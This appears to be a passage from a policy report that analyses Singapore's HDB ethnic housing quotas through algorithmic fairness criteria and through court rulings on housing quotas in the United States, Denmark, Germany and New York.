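*Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities* (2026) studies how to equalise people's final positions when they start from unequal ones. According to the paper, most work on fair division looks only at how an authority distributes goods. For *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), researchers interviewed policymakers about the choice between equal allocation and equal outcomes. Their slides described an AI system that would maximise the number of people leaving homelessness while guaranteeing one or the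 other. The system would put people with the same experiences in the same queue and serve each queue in order of arrival.

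## Equal treatment of individuals under a group cap

Selection rates describe groups, but a household that misses out on a flat usually wants to know whether HDB treated it fairly compared with other households. Computer scientists and economists have several tests for this, and the East block, where 200 households apply for 100 flats, can illustrate all of them. A Malay household has a 41.7 per cent chance of getting a flat because the Malay cap binds, and every other household has a 53.6 per cent chance.

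### Leaving ethnicity out

The simplest test is fairness through unawareness, which *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner et al., 2017) says an algorithm meets if it doesn't explicitly use a protected attribute such as race. HDB's draw passes because queue numbers don't depend on ethnicity, but flat selection fails because HDB checks each household's ethnic group before letting it choose a flat.

Kusner and colleagues consider the unawareness test too weak. In their example, an insurer charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one race also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The insurer passes the test because it never uses race, yet it overcharges members of that race. In a simple linear model, the insurer can remove the overcharge by adding race to the formula, which then separates the two reasons for buying a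 red car. Similarly, a housing cap on households that speak Malay at home would pass the test but turn away many of the same families as the present cap.

### The same household in another group

Counterfactual fairness compares a household with itself. In the notation used for the group criteria, where S = 1 means that the household gets a flat and G is its group, the test requires

P(S(G←a) = 1 | X = x, G = a) = P(S(G←b) = 1 | X = x, G = a)

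Here X is everything else the analyst knows about the household, and S(G←b) is the result the household would have had if its group had been b. To calculate S(G←b), the analyst needs a causal model of which facts about a household affect which others. She changes the group, recalculates whatever depends on it and leaves the rest unchanged.

Suppose a Malay household is 80th in the queue, and the 79 households ahead of it, 25 of them Malay, have all taken flats. There are 21 flats left, but HDB can't give it one because the Malay quota is full. If the household had been Chinese with the same queue number, it would have got a flat. Its chance before the draw would have been 75 in 141, or 53.2 per cent, instead of 41.7 per cent.

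A cap fails the test of counterfactual fairness by design, because it changes the ethnic mix of a block only by turning away households that HDB would have accepted had they belonged to another group. It can pass only where it never turns anyone away. Kusner and colleagues prove that a decision is counterfactually fair if it depends only on facts that group membership doesn't affect. A household's queue number is such a fact, so the ballot without a cap passes.

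The test is less clear about what else should change along with the group. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that an analyst must first choose which imaginary worlds to consider. If a family had always been Chinese, it might have had parents in Ang Mo Kio and never applied for the East block. But HDB's rule uses only the official classification, and some couples can see its effect directly. A couple with one Chinese and one Malay spouse may register as either. In the example above, with the same queue number, they would get a flat as a Chinese household but not as a Malay one.

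*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that counterfactual fairness adds little to a comparison of selection rates. The two tests agree in a single block, where the ballot passes both without the cap and fails both with it, but they can disagree across an estate. If Malay households lose five flats to the Malay cap in one block and gain five from the Chinese cap in another, the overall rates may be equal, even though households in the first block were denied flats because of their group.

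Kusner and colleagues mention versions of the test that permit some effects of group membership and forbid others. An analyst could permit the effect caused by the cap and check for any others, such as worse queue numbers for Malay households. That would be a useful audit of the ballot, but it would assume the cap itself is acceptable.

### When two households are alike

Individual fairness compares different households. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues require an algorithm to treat similar people similarly. They start from a metric d, which gives the distance between any two people for the task at hand, from 0 for identical to 1 for entirely different. If M(x) is the set of chances that person x faces, the rule is

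D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures how far apart the two sets of chances are. With only two possible results, a flat or no flat, D can simply be the difference between the two chances. In the East block that is 0.119. The cap therefore satisfies individual fairness only if the metric puts a Malay and a Chinese household that are otherwise identical at least 0.119 apart. If ethnicity doesn't count, their distance is 0 and the cap fails. The ballot without a cap passes under any metric, because everyone has the same chance.

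The result also depends on D. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a measure based on ratios may work better, and it gives about 0.25 for the East block. When flats are scarce, the difference in chances shrinks but the ratio does not, so a cap looks fairer under the simple difference.

Researchers disagree about whether the metric may include ethnicity. *Re-formalization of Individual Fairness* (2023) interprets the principle as comparing people regardless of the sensitive feature. This is equivalent to unawareness, and the cap violates it. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) allows the rule to differ between groups as long as it treats similar people within each group similarly. The ballot meets this version because applicants' chances differ only between Malays and everyone else.

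Dwork and colleagues leave the choice of metric to public debate. They expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and want it to stay open to revision. Someone who thinks HDB's task is to house families that need homes would say ethnicity is irrelevant, while someone who thinks the task is to fill a mixed block would say it matters.

The second view fits the metric badly. A Malay household and a Chinese one differ for the purpose of mixing only because of who has already moved in. In the West block, where 180 of the 200 applicants are Chinese, the Chinese cap puts Chinese households 16.7 points behind the others. A metric that allowed for both blocks would have to set the distance between Malay and Chinese households at 0.167 or more everywhere. Since distance is the same in both directions, it would also permit a 16-point penalty on Malay households in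 a block with hardly any Malay residents, which would do nothing for integration.

### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues discuss a case for deliberately treating groups differently. If the metric measures creditworthiness and most members of a minority have low scores, treating similar people alike gives the minority fewer good loans. To equalise the groups' rates, they still require similar treatment of similar people within each group but relax this between groups. Their method matches each member of the minority to members of the majority, minimising the total distance between matched people, and gives the minority member those matches' chances of a good loan. Alternatively, a regulator can adjust the metric so that the strongest members of each group count as similar, on the view that unequal access to resources has hidden some people's potential. Dwork and colleagues compare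 this adjustment to colleges adding points to disadvantaged applicants' test scores.

The within-group requirement prevents a lender from meeting its target with the minority's least qualified applicants and then citing their defaults as a reason to stop lending to the group. HDB's ballot meets this requirement because officials can't choose which 25 Malay households get flats.

But the two policies relax equal treatment with opposite effects on applicants. The cap makes the East block's equal rates unequal, whereas Dwork and colleagues relax equal treatment to bring the groups' rates together. Their argument supports the cap only if the block is compared with the surrounding population, where 13.6 per cent of households are Malay. The cap then moves the block closer to parity, from 30 per cent Malay to 25. A defender who makes that comparison has to explain why families who never applied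 should affect applicants' chances.

### Envy and justified envy

Economists usually test a division of goods by asking whether anyone would prefer someone else's share. *Envy-Freeness in House Allocation Problems* (2019) credits the idea to Foley in 1967 and Varian in 1974, and calls an allocation envy-free if everyone likes their own house at least as much as anyone else's. No such allocation exists if there are as many people as houses and everyone ranks the houses in the same order.

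In the East block, 100 households miss out and envy the 100 that don't, with or without the cap. Without it, an average of 30 of the envious households are Malay, and with it 35 are, but the total number of envious households doesn't change. The total can also fall because houses are left empty. Hosseini, Roy and Sethia (2025), in *Fair Societies*, give an example in which five people all envy someone. Moving all five ends the envy, but only because it leaves the three most popular houses empty.

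Hosseini and colleagues mention Singapore, where a Chinese applicant may give a lower rank to a flat in a neighbourhood that is 87 per cent Chinese because she knows the quota excludes her. If HDB measured envy from households' stated choices, it would miss hers.

Research on school choice uses a narrower idea called justified envy, which a pupil has if she prefers another pupil's school to her own and has higher priority there. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) traces the term to a 2003 paper by Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez and shows that an allocation is free of justified envy exactly when a set of cut-off scores can explain it. Without a cap, the East block has one cut-off, the 100th place in the queue. With the cap it has two, which on average fall at about 82nd place for Malay households and 107th for the others. A Malay household in 95th place may therefore miss out on a flat while a Chinese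 household in 105th place gets one.

Whether that envy is justified depends on the definition. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) explains how Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez built caps into deferred acceptance. Once a school has reached its cap for a type of pupil, a new applicant of that type can displace only someone of the same type. *Verifiable affirmative action in school admissions* (2025), which deals with Chinese high schools, likewise treats envy as justified only if it is towards pupils of the same type or those in open seats. Under either approach, the Malay household has no valid complaint, because no Malay household behind it in the queue has a flat.

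*School Choice Problems with Priority Adjustments* (2026) takes a middle position. It compares an original order, such as exam scores, with the order after a policy adjustment. Under its approach, the authority must eliminate envy that both orders support but may tolerate envy that only one supports. Only the original queue supports the Malay household's complaint, so the complaint has some basis, but the authority may still apply the cap.

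The definitions in *A Simple Method for School Choice Lotteries* (2026) require the envious pupil to have strictly higher priority, both before and after the draw. Before HDB's draw, households of the same status have equal priority, so the cap doesn't override anyone's stronger claim. This is still true after the draw if queue numbers only break ties. But if a queue number entitles a household to choose in that order, the cap takes that entitlement away from the households it blocks.

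### Envy between groups

Benabbou, Chakraborty and Zick, who had modelled HDB's caps, worked with Edith Elkind on a test for envy between groups. *Fairness Towards Groups of Agents in the Allocation of Indivisible Items* defines a group's value for a set of flats as the highest total value its members could get by dividing the flats among themselves. One group envies another if it values the other's flats more than its own. Because exact equality is often impossible, the test allows envy that would disappear if the other group gave up one flat.

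The criterion takes no account of a group's size except to limit how many flats it can use. If every household in the East block values every flat equally, it leads to a surprising result:

| Rule | Chinese (120 applicants) | Malay (60) | Indian/Others (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot without a cap | 60 flats | 30 flats | 10 flats |
| Ballot with the Malay cap | 64 | 25 | 11 |
| No group envies another by more than one flat | 40 | 40 | 20 |

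Every Indian/Others household would get a flat, compared with two-thirds of Malay households and one-third of Chinese ones. Malay households would also hold 40 per cent of the block, far above the cap.

Meeting the criterion can also leave flats unused. The allocation with the highest total welfare that meets it may hold back a flat that someone wants, and finding that allocation is NP-complete even with three groups. In simulations with 100 flats and 100 households in Singapore's ethnic proportions, a standard method wasted 39 per cent of the flats. When the researchers changed the method to give each flat to whichever unenvied group gained most from it, it wasted none. They also prove that when each household either wants a given flat or doesn't, a fast method can always meet the criterion without waste.

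A successor paper, *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations When Valuations Don't Add Up* (2020), models Singapore's quotas as part of what each group values. Malay households as a group would then place no value on a 26th flat in the East block, so they couldn't envy the Chinese households' 64 flats. An envy test therefore can't show that the cap is unfair, because the valuations already treat the flats it denies a group as worthless to that group.

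*On the Notion of Envy Among Groups of Agents in House Allocation*, a later paper by Gross–Humbert, Benabbou and colleagues, shows that existing criteria fail when groups differ in size and each person gets at most one item. It proposes comparing subgroups of the same size. Sixty Malay applicants would then be compared with 60 of the Chinese applicants. Under the cap, the Malay applicants get 25 flats, while 60 Chinese applicants get 32 on average.

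Cembrano, Moraga and Verdugo (2025), in *Near-feasible Fair Allocations in Two-sided Markets*, scale envy by size instead. The value a group assigns to its own allocation, divided by the value it assigns to another group's, must be at least the ratio of the groups' sizes. For Malay and Chinese applicants that ratio is 0.5. The uncapped ballot meets it on average, with 30 flats against 60, but the capped one reaches only 0.39. Cembrano and colleagues show that an authority can come close to such targets for several kinds of group at once, such as ethnic and income groups, if it may exceed capacities slightly. That is possible for a school, which can admit a few more pupils, but not for a finished block of flats.

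In *Centralized Group Equitability and Individual Envy-Freeness in the Allocation of Indivisible Items*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) look for allocations that are fair to both individuals and groups, such as when a city council divides homes among communities. They require that any envy between individuals would disappear if one item were removed from the envied person's share, and that each group receive nearly the same average value per member, as judged by the council. They prove that both requirements can be met if all recipients have the same preferences, if the council and the recipients rank the items in the same order, or if the council sorts items into only two classes. The East block meets these conditions when its flats are identical, so fairness to individuals doesn't conflict with fairness to groups there. But the proofs don't include a cap, and with one, both requirements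 can be met only if some flats stay empty.

### Equal chances within the quotas

An authority that keeps its quota can still make individual chances as equal as the quota allows. Researchers have developed this approach furthest for citizens' assemblies, panels of randomly selected residents who deliberate on public policy. Organisers invite thousands of people at random, but usually only 2 to 5 per cent agree to take part, and some groups, such as graduates, volunteer more than others. Organisers therefore set quotas, for example 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40. To meet these quotas, they must give volunteers from underrepresented groups a higher chance of selection than other volunteers.

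Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, compared a widely used method, Legacy, with one of their own, Leximin. Legacy adds people to the panel one at a time, choosing at random among those who seem unlikely to cause a breach of the quotas later. Leximin chooses a lottery over whole panels:

1. It starts with a few panels that meet the quotas and finds the fairest probabilities to give them.
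2. It searches for another valid panel that would make the lottery fairer, adds it and recalculates.
3. When no panel would improve the lottery, it draws one.

The "fairest" chances under Leximin are those in which the lowest individual chance is as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Flanigan and colleagues tested Leximin and Legacy on data from ten real assemblies. The figures for Legacy are upper estimates from 10,000 simulated draws.

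| Organiser | Volunteers | Places | Chance if all were equal | Lowest chance, Legacy | Lowest chance, Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation (a) | 312 | 35 | 11.2% | 0.32% | 6.7% |
| Sortition Foundation (b) | 250 | 20 | 8.0% | 0.17% | 4.0% |
| Sortition Foundation (c) | 161 | 44 | 27.3% | 0.15% | 8.6% |
| Sortition Foundation (d) | 404 | 40 | 9.9% | 0.11% | 4.7% |
| Sortition Foundation (e) | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | 0.03% | 2.6% |
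| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | 0.03% | 2.4% |
| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | 0.09% | 5.1% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | 2.24% | 32.5% |
| Of By For | 321 | 30 | 9.3% | 0.03% | 4.7% |

Legacy gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection, typically those with several over-represented traits, although the quotas didn't require it. In the median assembly, 46 per cent of volunteers had a lower chance under Legacy than anyone had under Leximin. The Sortition Foundation had used Leximin for more than 40 panels by June 2021. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers turned the result into a public draw among 1,000 numbered panels, so a volunteer who was on 47 of them could see that her chance was 4.7 per cent.

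*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) shows that volunteers can gain by misreporting their traits, because Leximin raises low chances without limiting high ones. If the rule minimises the highest chance instead, many people are left with no chance. Misreporting is less of a risk for HDB because it uses official ethnic records, although mixed couples could register in whichever group had better odds.

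In the East block, Leximin could hardly improve on HDB's ballot. The chances of the 60 Malay applicants add up to the average number of flats they receive, which the cap limits to 25. Their average chance, and therefore the lowest, can't exceed 25/60, or 41.7 per cent. A lottery that always gave 25 flats to Malay households and 75 to the others would reach that ceiling. HDB's ballot falls about 0.1 points short because in some draws fewer than 25 Malay households come up in time. The gap between 41.7 and 53.6 per cent therefore comes from the cap, not the draw. To remove it while keeping the cap, HDB would have to lower everyone else's chance to 41.7 per cent and leave about 17 flats empty.

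When households choose among blocks, the order of the draw can also cause inequality. In the earlier example of blocks A and B, HDB could house all 200 households under the cap, but some queue orders left 15 Malay households without a flat. HDB could instead hold a lottery over complete allocations, as Leximin does over complete panels, and include only those that house everyone. Every household would then be certain of a flat, but HDB would have to assign some households to blocks, including some that would have chosen a different block if they had been early in the queue.

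### The complaint about the group line

A Malay applicant could answer that HDB put her in a group with a lower chance of getting a flat, and that equal odds within the group don't address this. A cap of one Malay household per block would also meet the standard of equal odds within the group, as long as all 60 Malay applicants had the same chance of getting that one flat.

Defenders of the cap can concede that the lottery doesn't justify it. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026), which proposes drawing panels as randomly as the quotas permit, notes that organisers already have to justify their quotas. If HDB can justify the cap, an equal lottery ensures that no applicant loses more than the cap requires. It also makes the loss measurable, at 8.3 percentage points for a Malay household in the East block.

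The best reply to the applicant is that the caps sometimes help her. In the West block, the Chinese cap gives her a 65 per cent chance of a flat, compared with 48.3 per cent for a Chinese household. Roughly half of all constrained blocks are at the Chinese cap, so a minority household looking for a new flat may gain from a cap as well as lose from one. She can reasonably accept a rule that sometimes keeps her from getting a flat if it also sometimes helps her and she shares in the benefits of mixed blocks. How far this holds depends on which caps bind in the ballots that Malay families enter, which HDB doesn't publish. It holds less well for resale, where minority owners bear most of the burden.

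## How courts have judged ethnic quotas in housing

Some households that were denied a home under a quota have sued. Judges in the United States and Europe apply laws against discrimination, so they ask whether integration can justify a rule that would otherwise be illegal.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating a person worse because of race or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. Under the European Union's Race Equality Directive of 2000, an authority can defend an indirectly discriminatory rule if the rule has a legitimate aim and its means are "appropriate and necessary", according to a training presentation for lawyers by Rosenberg Khwaja. The directive has no such general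 defence for direct discrimination.

An ethnic cap looks like direct discrimination. When a block is at its Malay cap, HDB turns away a Malay household that it would have accepted if the household were Chinese. Counterfactual fairness expresses the same comparison as a formula. Under the directive, a good motive doesn't change whether a rule is direct discrimination, although governments may take "positive action" to compensate for ethnic disadvantage. A cap can also burden one group more than others even if every group has one.

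If an authority replaces ethnicity with income or address, any discrimination is likely to be indirect, so the authority gets a chance to justify its rule. The outcome of a case can therefore depend on whether a criterion is ethnic or only overlaps with ethnicity.

### Starrett City

The best-known American case concerned Starrett City, a private but heavily subsidised complex of 46 towers and 5,881 rental flats in Brooklyn. Neighbours feared it would house only minorities, and New York City approved it in return for a promise of racial integration. From the mid-1970s the owners kept each racial group's share of the flats nearly constant. When a tenant left, they offered the flat to an applicant of a similar race or national origin. HDB's resale rule is looser because it restricts buyers only once an ethnic cap is reached.

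The figures below come from the appeal judgment, the Second Circuit's *United States v. Starrett City Associates* (1988), and its dissent.

| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target share of flats | 64% | 22% | 8% |
| Share of flats, January 1984 | 64.7% | 20.8% | 7.9% |
| Share of waiting list, October 1985 | 21.9% | 53.7% | 18% |
| Average wait for a two-bedroom flat | 2 months | 20 months | not given |
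| Average wait for a one-bedroom flat | 4 months | 11 months | not given |

The waiting list overstates the share of applicants who were Black, because Black applicants waited longer and so stayed on the list longer. Their waiting times are clearer evidence of the burden on them.

Black applicants sued the owners of Starrett City in 1979 and settled in 1984, when the owners agreed to make 35 more flats a year available to minorities for five years. A month after the settlement, the federal government sued the owners under the Fair Housing Act of 1968. The district court ruled for the government in May 1987 in *U.S. v. Starrett City Associates* (1987), and the Second Circuit upheld the ruling by two votes to one.

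The owners argued that without quotas white tenants would leave once the minority share passed a "tipping point", and the complex would become segregated. Dhanabalan feared the same process in Singapore. The owners' experts disagreed about where that point was. One reported estimates from 1 to 60 per cent minority residents, with a consensus between 10 and 20 per cent, while another put it at about 40 per cent Black for Starrett City. The district judge thought this "wide elasticity" weakened the argument, and noted that the owners had raised their quota without difficulty to settle the first lawsuit.

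The appeal judges accepted that quotas serve the Act's aim of integration, but found that they violate its ban on discrimination. To decide how far the first could excuse the second, they borrowed tests from Supreme Court cases on affirmative action, mostly in employment. Starrett City failed all of them:

- A racial plan must be temporary and end when it reaches a defined goal. The quotas had run for ten years, and the owners wanted at least fifteen more. If white tenants might always leave, the quotas would never have a natural end.
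- A quota should generally respond to past discrimination or imbalance within the organisation that uses it. Starrett City had been integrated from the start.
- Courts had generally upheld quotas that gave minorities access. Starrett City's quotas were a ceiling on minorities, the people whose housing opportunities Congress had meant to widen.

*Otero* (1973) had allowed race to be considered in renting out new public housing. The majority said that case was different because it concerned a single decision about who would first move in. They also said that race is not always an improper consideration in promoting integration. Their ruling covers "rigid racial quotas of indefinite duration" that restrict minorities' access to scarce housing.

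Judge Jon Newman dissented. He agreed that the Act's literal wording covered the quotas, but thought Congress had passed it to end segregation and had never considered landlords who wanted mixed buildings. He found nothing in the Act that made a temporary racial policy legal but a lasting one illegal. He also wanted a trial on whether the quotas were still necessary, since nearby estates without them had become segregated, including one across the street.

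That evidence didn't matter to the majority, because it considered a permanent ceiling illegal even if it worked. The case therefore didn't settle whether Starrett City would have tipped. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, and it has since become stricter about racial classifications. In 2023 it struck down Harvard's race-conscious admissions, partly because the programme had no logical end point.

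### Denmark's "non-Western" criterion

Denmark's parliament chose a different method in 2018, passing a law that sorts public housing estates of at least 1,000 residents by their social problems and then by where the residents' families came from. An estate counts as vulnerable if it does badly on at least two of employment, crime, education and income. If more than half the residents are also "immigrants and descendants from non-Western countries", it becomes a "parallel society", and if it remains one for five years, a "transformation area". The last two categories were formerly called "ghetto" and "hard ghetto" (De Vries, 2025, *Discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin*). The government officially dropped the word "ghetto" in 2021.

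The owner of a transformation area must adopt a plan to reduce the share of family public housing. The law as passed in 2018 limited that share to 40 per cent by 2030. The owner may demolish flats, convert them or sell them to private developers, and some tenants lose their leases. Singapore's cap, by contrast, lets existing residents stay and restricts who may replace them.

Suppose two estates have identical employment, crime, education and income figures, but one is 55 per cent "non-Western" and the other 45 per cent. After five years, only the first must cut its public housing. Its tenants are then more likely to lose their homes than tenants in the second, whether or not they are of Danish descent. EU law can also protect the tenants of Danish descent. In *CHEZ* (2015), the Court of Justice let a Bulgarian shopkeeper who was not Roma complain of discrimination because an electricity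 company had put meters out of reach in her mostly Roma district.

The case that tested the Danish law came from estates in Slagelse and Copenhagen. The Slagelse estate, Ringparken, became a "tough ghetto area" on 1 December 2018. It met all four social conditions, and 55.6 per cent of its residents were in the "non-Western" category, according to the Eastern High Court (2023). The court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice, asking whether the category amounts to ethnic origin under the directive and whether the law discriminates directly or indirectly (EU Law Analysis, 2026).

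Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the Court on 13 February 2025 that the Danish law was direct discrimination, according to the CJEU's *Opinion of the Advocate General in the case C-417/23* (2025). She accepted that people from "non-Western" countries are ethnically diverse, but in her view they were one group because Danish lawmakers believed they lacked something "Western" people had.

The Court was more cautious and left the decision to the national judges. Its Grand Chamber judgment of 18 December 2025, summarised in the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-417/23* (2025), explained when such a law may discriminate. The law could be discriminatory if ethnic origin was a decisive consideration when parliament adopted it. The Court also pointed to the greater risk of losing a lease in these areas than in others with similar social problems. If the discrimination is only indirect,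 national judges must consider whether the measure is proportionate, taking account of the right to respect for one's home.

Legal scholars disagreed about this caution. One told Courthouse News that lawmakers' repeated use of words such as "ghetto" could now help prove discrimination. Dagmar Schiek, a professor in Dublin, thought the Court should have said that a law singling out "non-Western" people for harsher housing rules was already ethnic discrimination. *When Context Disappears* (Atalay, 2026) also criticised the judgment.

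Denmark's Supreme Court ruled on 23 November 2026 in a different dispute, about the Nøjsomhed estate in Helsingør, and upheld a 2022 judgment in favour of the housing association Boliggården. The court had paused seven tenants' cases on 19 December 2022 to wait for the EU Court. According to B.T.'s *Højesteret* (2026), the government listed the estate in 2018, and Boliggården adopted a plan in 2019 to get it off the list. In January 2020 the association told tenants in seven stairwells that they would have to move, and it ended 91 leases.

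According to The Jerusalem Post's *Danish court backs 'ghetto law' evictions, hard line stance on immigration*, Denmark's Supreme Court held that the "non-Western" criterion is neutral and doesn't measure ethnic origin. Therefore, even if the association aimed to reduce the "non-Western" share to 50 per cent or less, that would not be direct discrimination. The judges also found no evidence that the terminations had put particular ethnic groups at a disadvantage. The court's own notice, *Om forskelsbehandling på grund af etnicitet* (Højesteret, 2026), states that the criterion was neither direct nor indirect discrimination.

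The second finding depends on what counts as a group. A plan aimed at estates that are more than half "non-Western" affects "non-Western" residents disproportionately almost by definition. If a tenant has to show that it disadvantages Turks, Somalis or Pakistanis in particular, the same figures may not prove it. The Danish judges did not treat "non-Western" as an ethnic group, an approach the Advocate General had rejected. Frederik Waage, a law professor at the University of Southern Denmark, said the EU ruling left Danish courts some leeway and that they were using all of it. The tenants' lawyer, Eddie Khawaja, said the judges had looked more at the law's wording than at how it worked in practice.

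The Nøjsomhed plan also raises doubts about whether evictions serve integration. MiGAZIN's *Dänemarks „Ghetto-Gesetz“* (2026) reports that the estate fell below the law's 1,000-resident threshold after the rebuilding. An owner can therefore avoid the stricter rules by housing fewer people, whatever the ethnic mix of the remaining residents. The ruling gives lawmakers little reason to revise the Act. Housing minister Jacob Mark welcomed the ruling and said that the law strengthens "security, social cohesion, and integration".

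### Germany's exception for balanced housing

Germany's equal treatment act of 2006 includes an integration defence. Section 19(3) allows landlords to treat people differently when letting homes if the aim is to create or keep socially stable groups of residents, balanced settlements and balanced economic, social and cultural conditions.

A housing company could read the clause as permission to limit the number of Turkish families in a building. On a narrower reading, the company may mix tenants by income, age or household size, or favour under-represented groups, but may not reject anyone because of ethnic origin. The narrower reading fits EU law better, since the directive has no exception for balanced neighbourhoods and German judges must interpret national law in line with the directive as far as they can. The United Nations committee on racial discrimination warned in 2008 that the clause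 could lead to indirect ethnic discrimination.

The EU Court of Justice's ruling in the Danish case makes the broad reading harder to defend. The Danish government could at least argue that "non-Western" was not an ethnic category, but a landlord who counts Turkish families can't. A clause in national law also can't authorise what the directive forbids.

### New York's community preference

A rule can also affect the ethnic mix without mentioning ethnicity. From 2002, New York City reserved half the flats in its affordable housing lotteries for people already living in the surrounding community district. The city argued that residents who had stayed through a neighbourhood's bad years should benefit from its recovery and needed protection from displacement. Two Black New Yorkers sued in 2015, arguing that in a segregated city, a preference for locals favours whichever group already dominates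 a district and so preserves segregation.

Suppose 1,000 households enter a lottery for 100 flats. One hundred of the households live in the district, 70 of them white, and the other 900 live elsewhere, 180 of them white. The city first fills the flats reserved for locals, and locals who miss out then compete with everyone else for the remaining flats.

| Flats reserved for locals | White households housed, on average | White selection rate | Selection rate for others | Others' rate ÷ white rate |
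|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 10% | 10% | 1.00 |
| 50 | 46 | 18.5% | 7.2% | 0.39 |
| 20 | 33 | 13.3% | 8.9% | 0.67 |
| 15 | 31 | 12.5% | 9.2% | 0.74 |

The city settled before trial in January 2024, so no court decided whether the protection against displacement justified the effect on segregation. The city agreed to cut the preference to 20 per cent of flats until the end of April 2029 and 15 per cent after that. In the example, these cuts raise the ratio from 0.39 to 0.67 and then to 0.74, still below the four-fifths threshold, although different applicant numbers would give different results. In a mostly Black or Hispanic district, the same preference would favour those groups.

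### Disparate impact after 2015

The New York plaintiffs could rely on a Supreme Court decision from the month before they sued. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Court held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination. A plaintiff must first show that a particular policy causes a disparity, since unequal numbers alone are not enough. If the defendant then shows that the policy serves a valid interest, the plaintiff can still win by identifying another policy that would serve that interest with less discriminatory effect.

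The Court also warned against using the doctrine to push developers and cities into racial quotas. A neutral rule with unequal effects may be illegal if one with less unequal effects would work, but an American housing authority that sets racial targets to equalise the results risks a claim of intentional discrimination.

The federal government has since turned against disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases the lowest priority. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed deleting its disparate impact regulation and leaving the standard to the courts. HUD can't overturn the Supreme Court's reading of the Act, so tenants and civil rights groups can still sue unless the Court or Congress changes the law. But they have little federal help, and judges have more say over how the test works.

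### The EIP under Singapore's constitution

Singapore has no general statute against housing discrimination comparable to the Fair Housing Act. HDB applies the caps as administrative rules, through its power to approve sales and through the terms that buyers accept. A challenger would have to rely mainly on the constitution.

Article 12(1) of Singapore's Constitution guarantees equality before the law. To apply it, courts ask whether a rule's categories are clear and rationally related to its purpose. The ethnic caps would probably pass, since official records list each person's ethnicity and limiting each group's share plainly relates to mixing. Under this test, judges don't ask whether another rule would work as well while burdening people less.

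Article 12(2) is more of an obstacle. It bars discrimination against citizens "on the ground only of religion, race, descent or place of birth", including in the administration of any law on acquiring or disposing of property. A Malay owner who can't sell to a Chinese buyer could argue that race is the only reason. The government could answer that the reason is the block's ethnic mix, that every group has a cap, and that buyers accept the rule by contract. The argument about ethnic mix is weak for an individual sale, because once the block is at its cap, the buyer's ethnicity alone decides whether the sale goes ahead. There appears to be no reported judgment on how the clause applies to the EIP.

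Article 152 makes the government responsible for constantly caring for the interests of racial and religious minorities, and recognises the special position of Malays. Officials could cite it to defend mixed estates as protecting minorities from isolation and neglect, while a minority seller could cite it to object that the Chinese cap lowers the price of her home.

The tests from Starrett City would be harder for the EIP to pass. The caps have run since 1989 without an end date, and the government defends them much as Starrett City's owners defended theirs, as a safeguard against clustering that would otherwise return. The burden is less one-sided than it was in Brooklyn. When HDB sells new flats, the Chinese cap keeps at least 13 in every 100 open to minorities, so it works like the access quotas that American judges had generally upheld. On resale, however, the same cap removes most of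 a minority owner's possible buyers. The Malay and Indian/Others caps limit minorities in both new sales and resales.

An EU court that treated the caps as direct discrimination would not consider whether milder measures could work. If a court did consider this, the government's best evidence would be that a reserve fills every flat but can't prevent an enclave, and that in 1989 the minister considered using amenities to influence where people live and judged it too slow. That evidence supports having some cap, but it doesn't show that minority sellers must pay for it. HDB already buys back a few flats. If it bought more of them at the price an unrestricted buyer would pay, the state would bear the cost instead of the seller, and the ethnic limits would stay the same.

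## Whether a fairness metric can stand in for a collective goal

Judges in these cases had to weigh integration against equal treatment, and they disagreed. A housing agency could avoid that argument by accepting any allocation that passes a chosen fairness metric, but only if passing the metric reliably showed that the blocks were mixed.

### Equal rates and different neighbours

The case against relying on a metric has three premises:

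1. Whether a block is integrated depends on who lives beside whom.
2. Standard fairness metrics depend only on how often members of each group get a flat, or on how often the agency makes mistakes about them.
3. Two allocations can give every group the same rates but different neighbours.

If these are true, passing the test neither shows that the blocks are mixed nor rules it out.

The claim about rates follows from how researchers define the metrics. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) use "classification parity" for any measure calculated from a table of each group's decisions and outcomes, including demographic parity and equal error rates. The table records whether a household got a flat, but not who lives next door. Individual and counterfactual fairness work differently, but they also compare households' chances of getting a flat,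 not who their neighbours are.

The two-block example shows that allocations with equal selection rates can differ in how segregated they are. If each household values its less preferred block at 0.6, every household gets a flat with or without the Malay cap. Both groups' selection rates are then 100 per cent, so demographic parity holds exactly in both cases, but the dissimilarity index is 0.40 without the cap and 0 with it.

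An analyst could instead count the households that get their first choice. Without the cap, every household gets its first choice, compared with 70 per cent of Malay households and 90 per cent of Chinese households under the cap. This metric distinguishes the two allocations, but it scores the segregated one higher.

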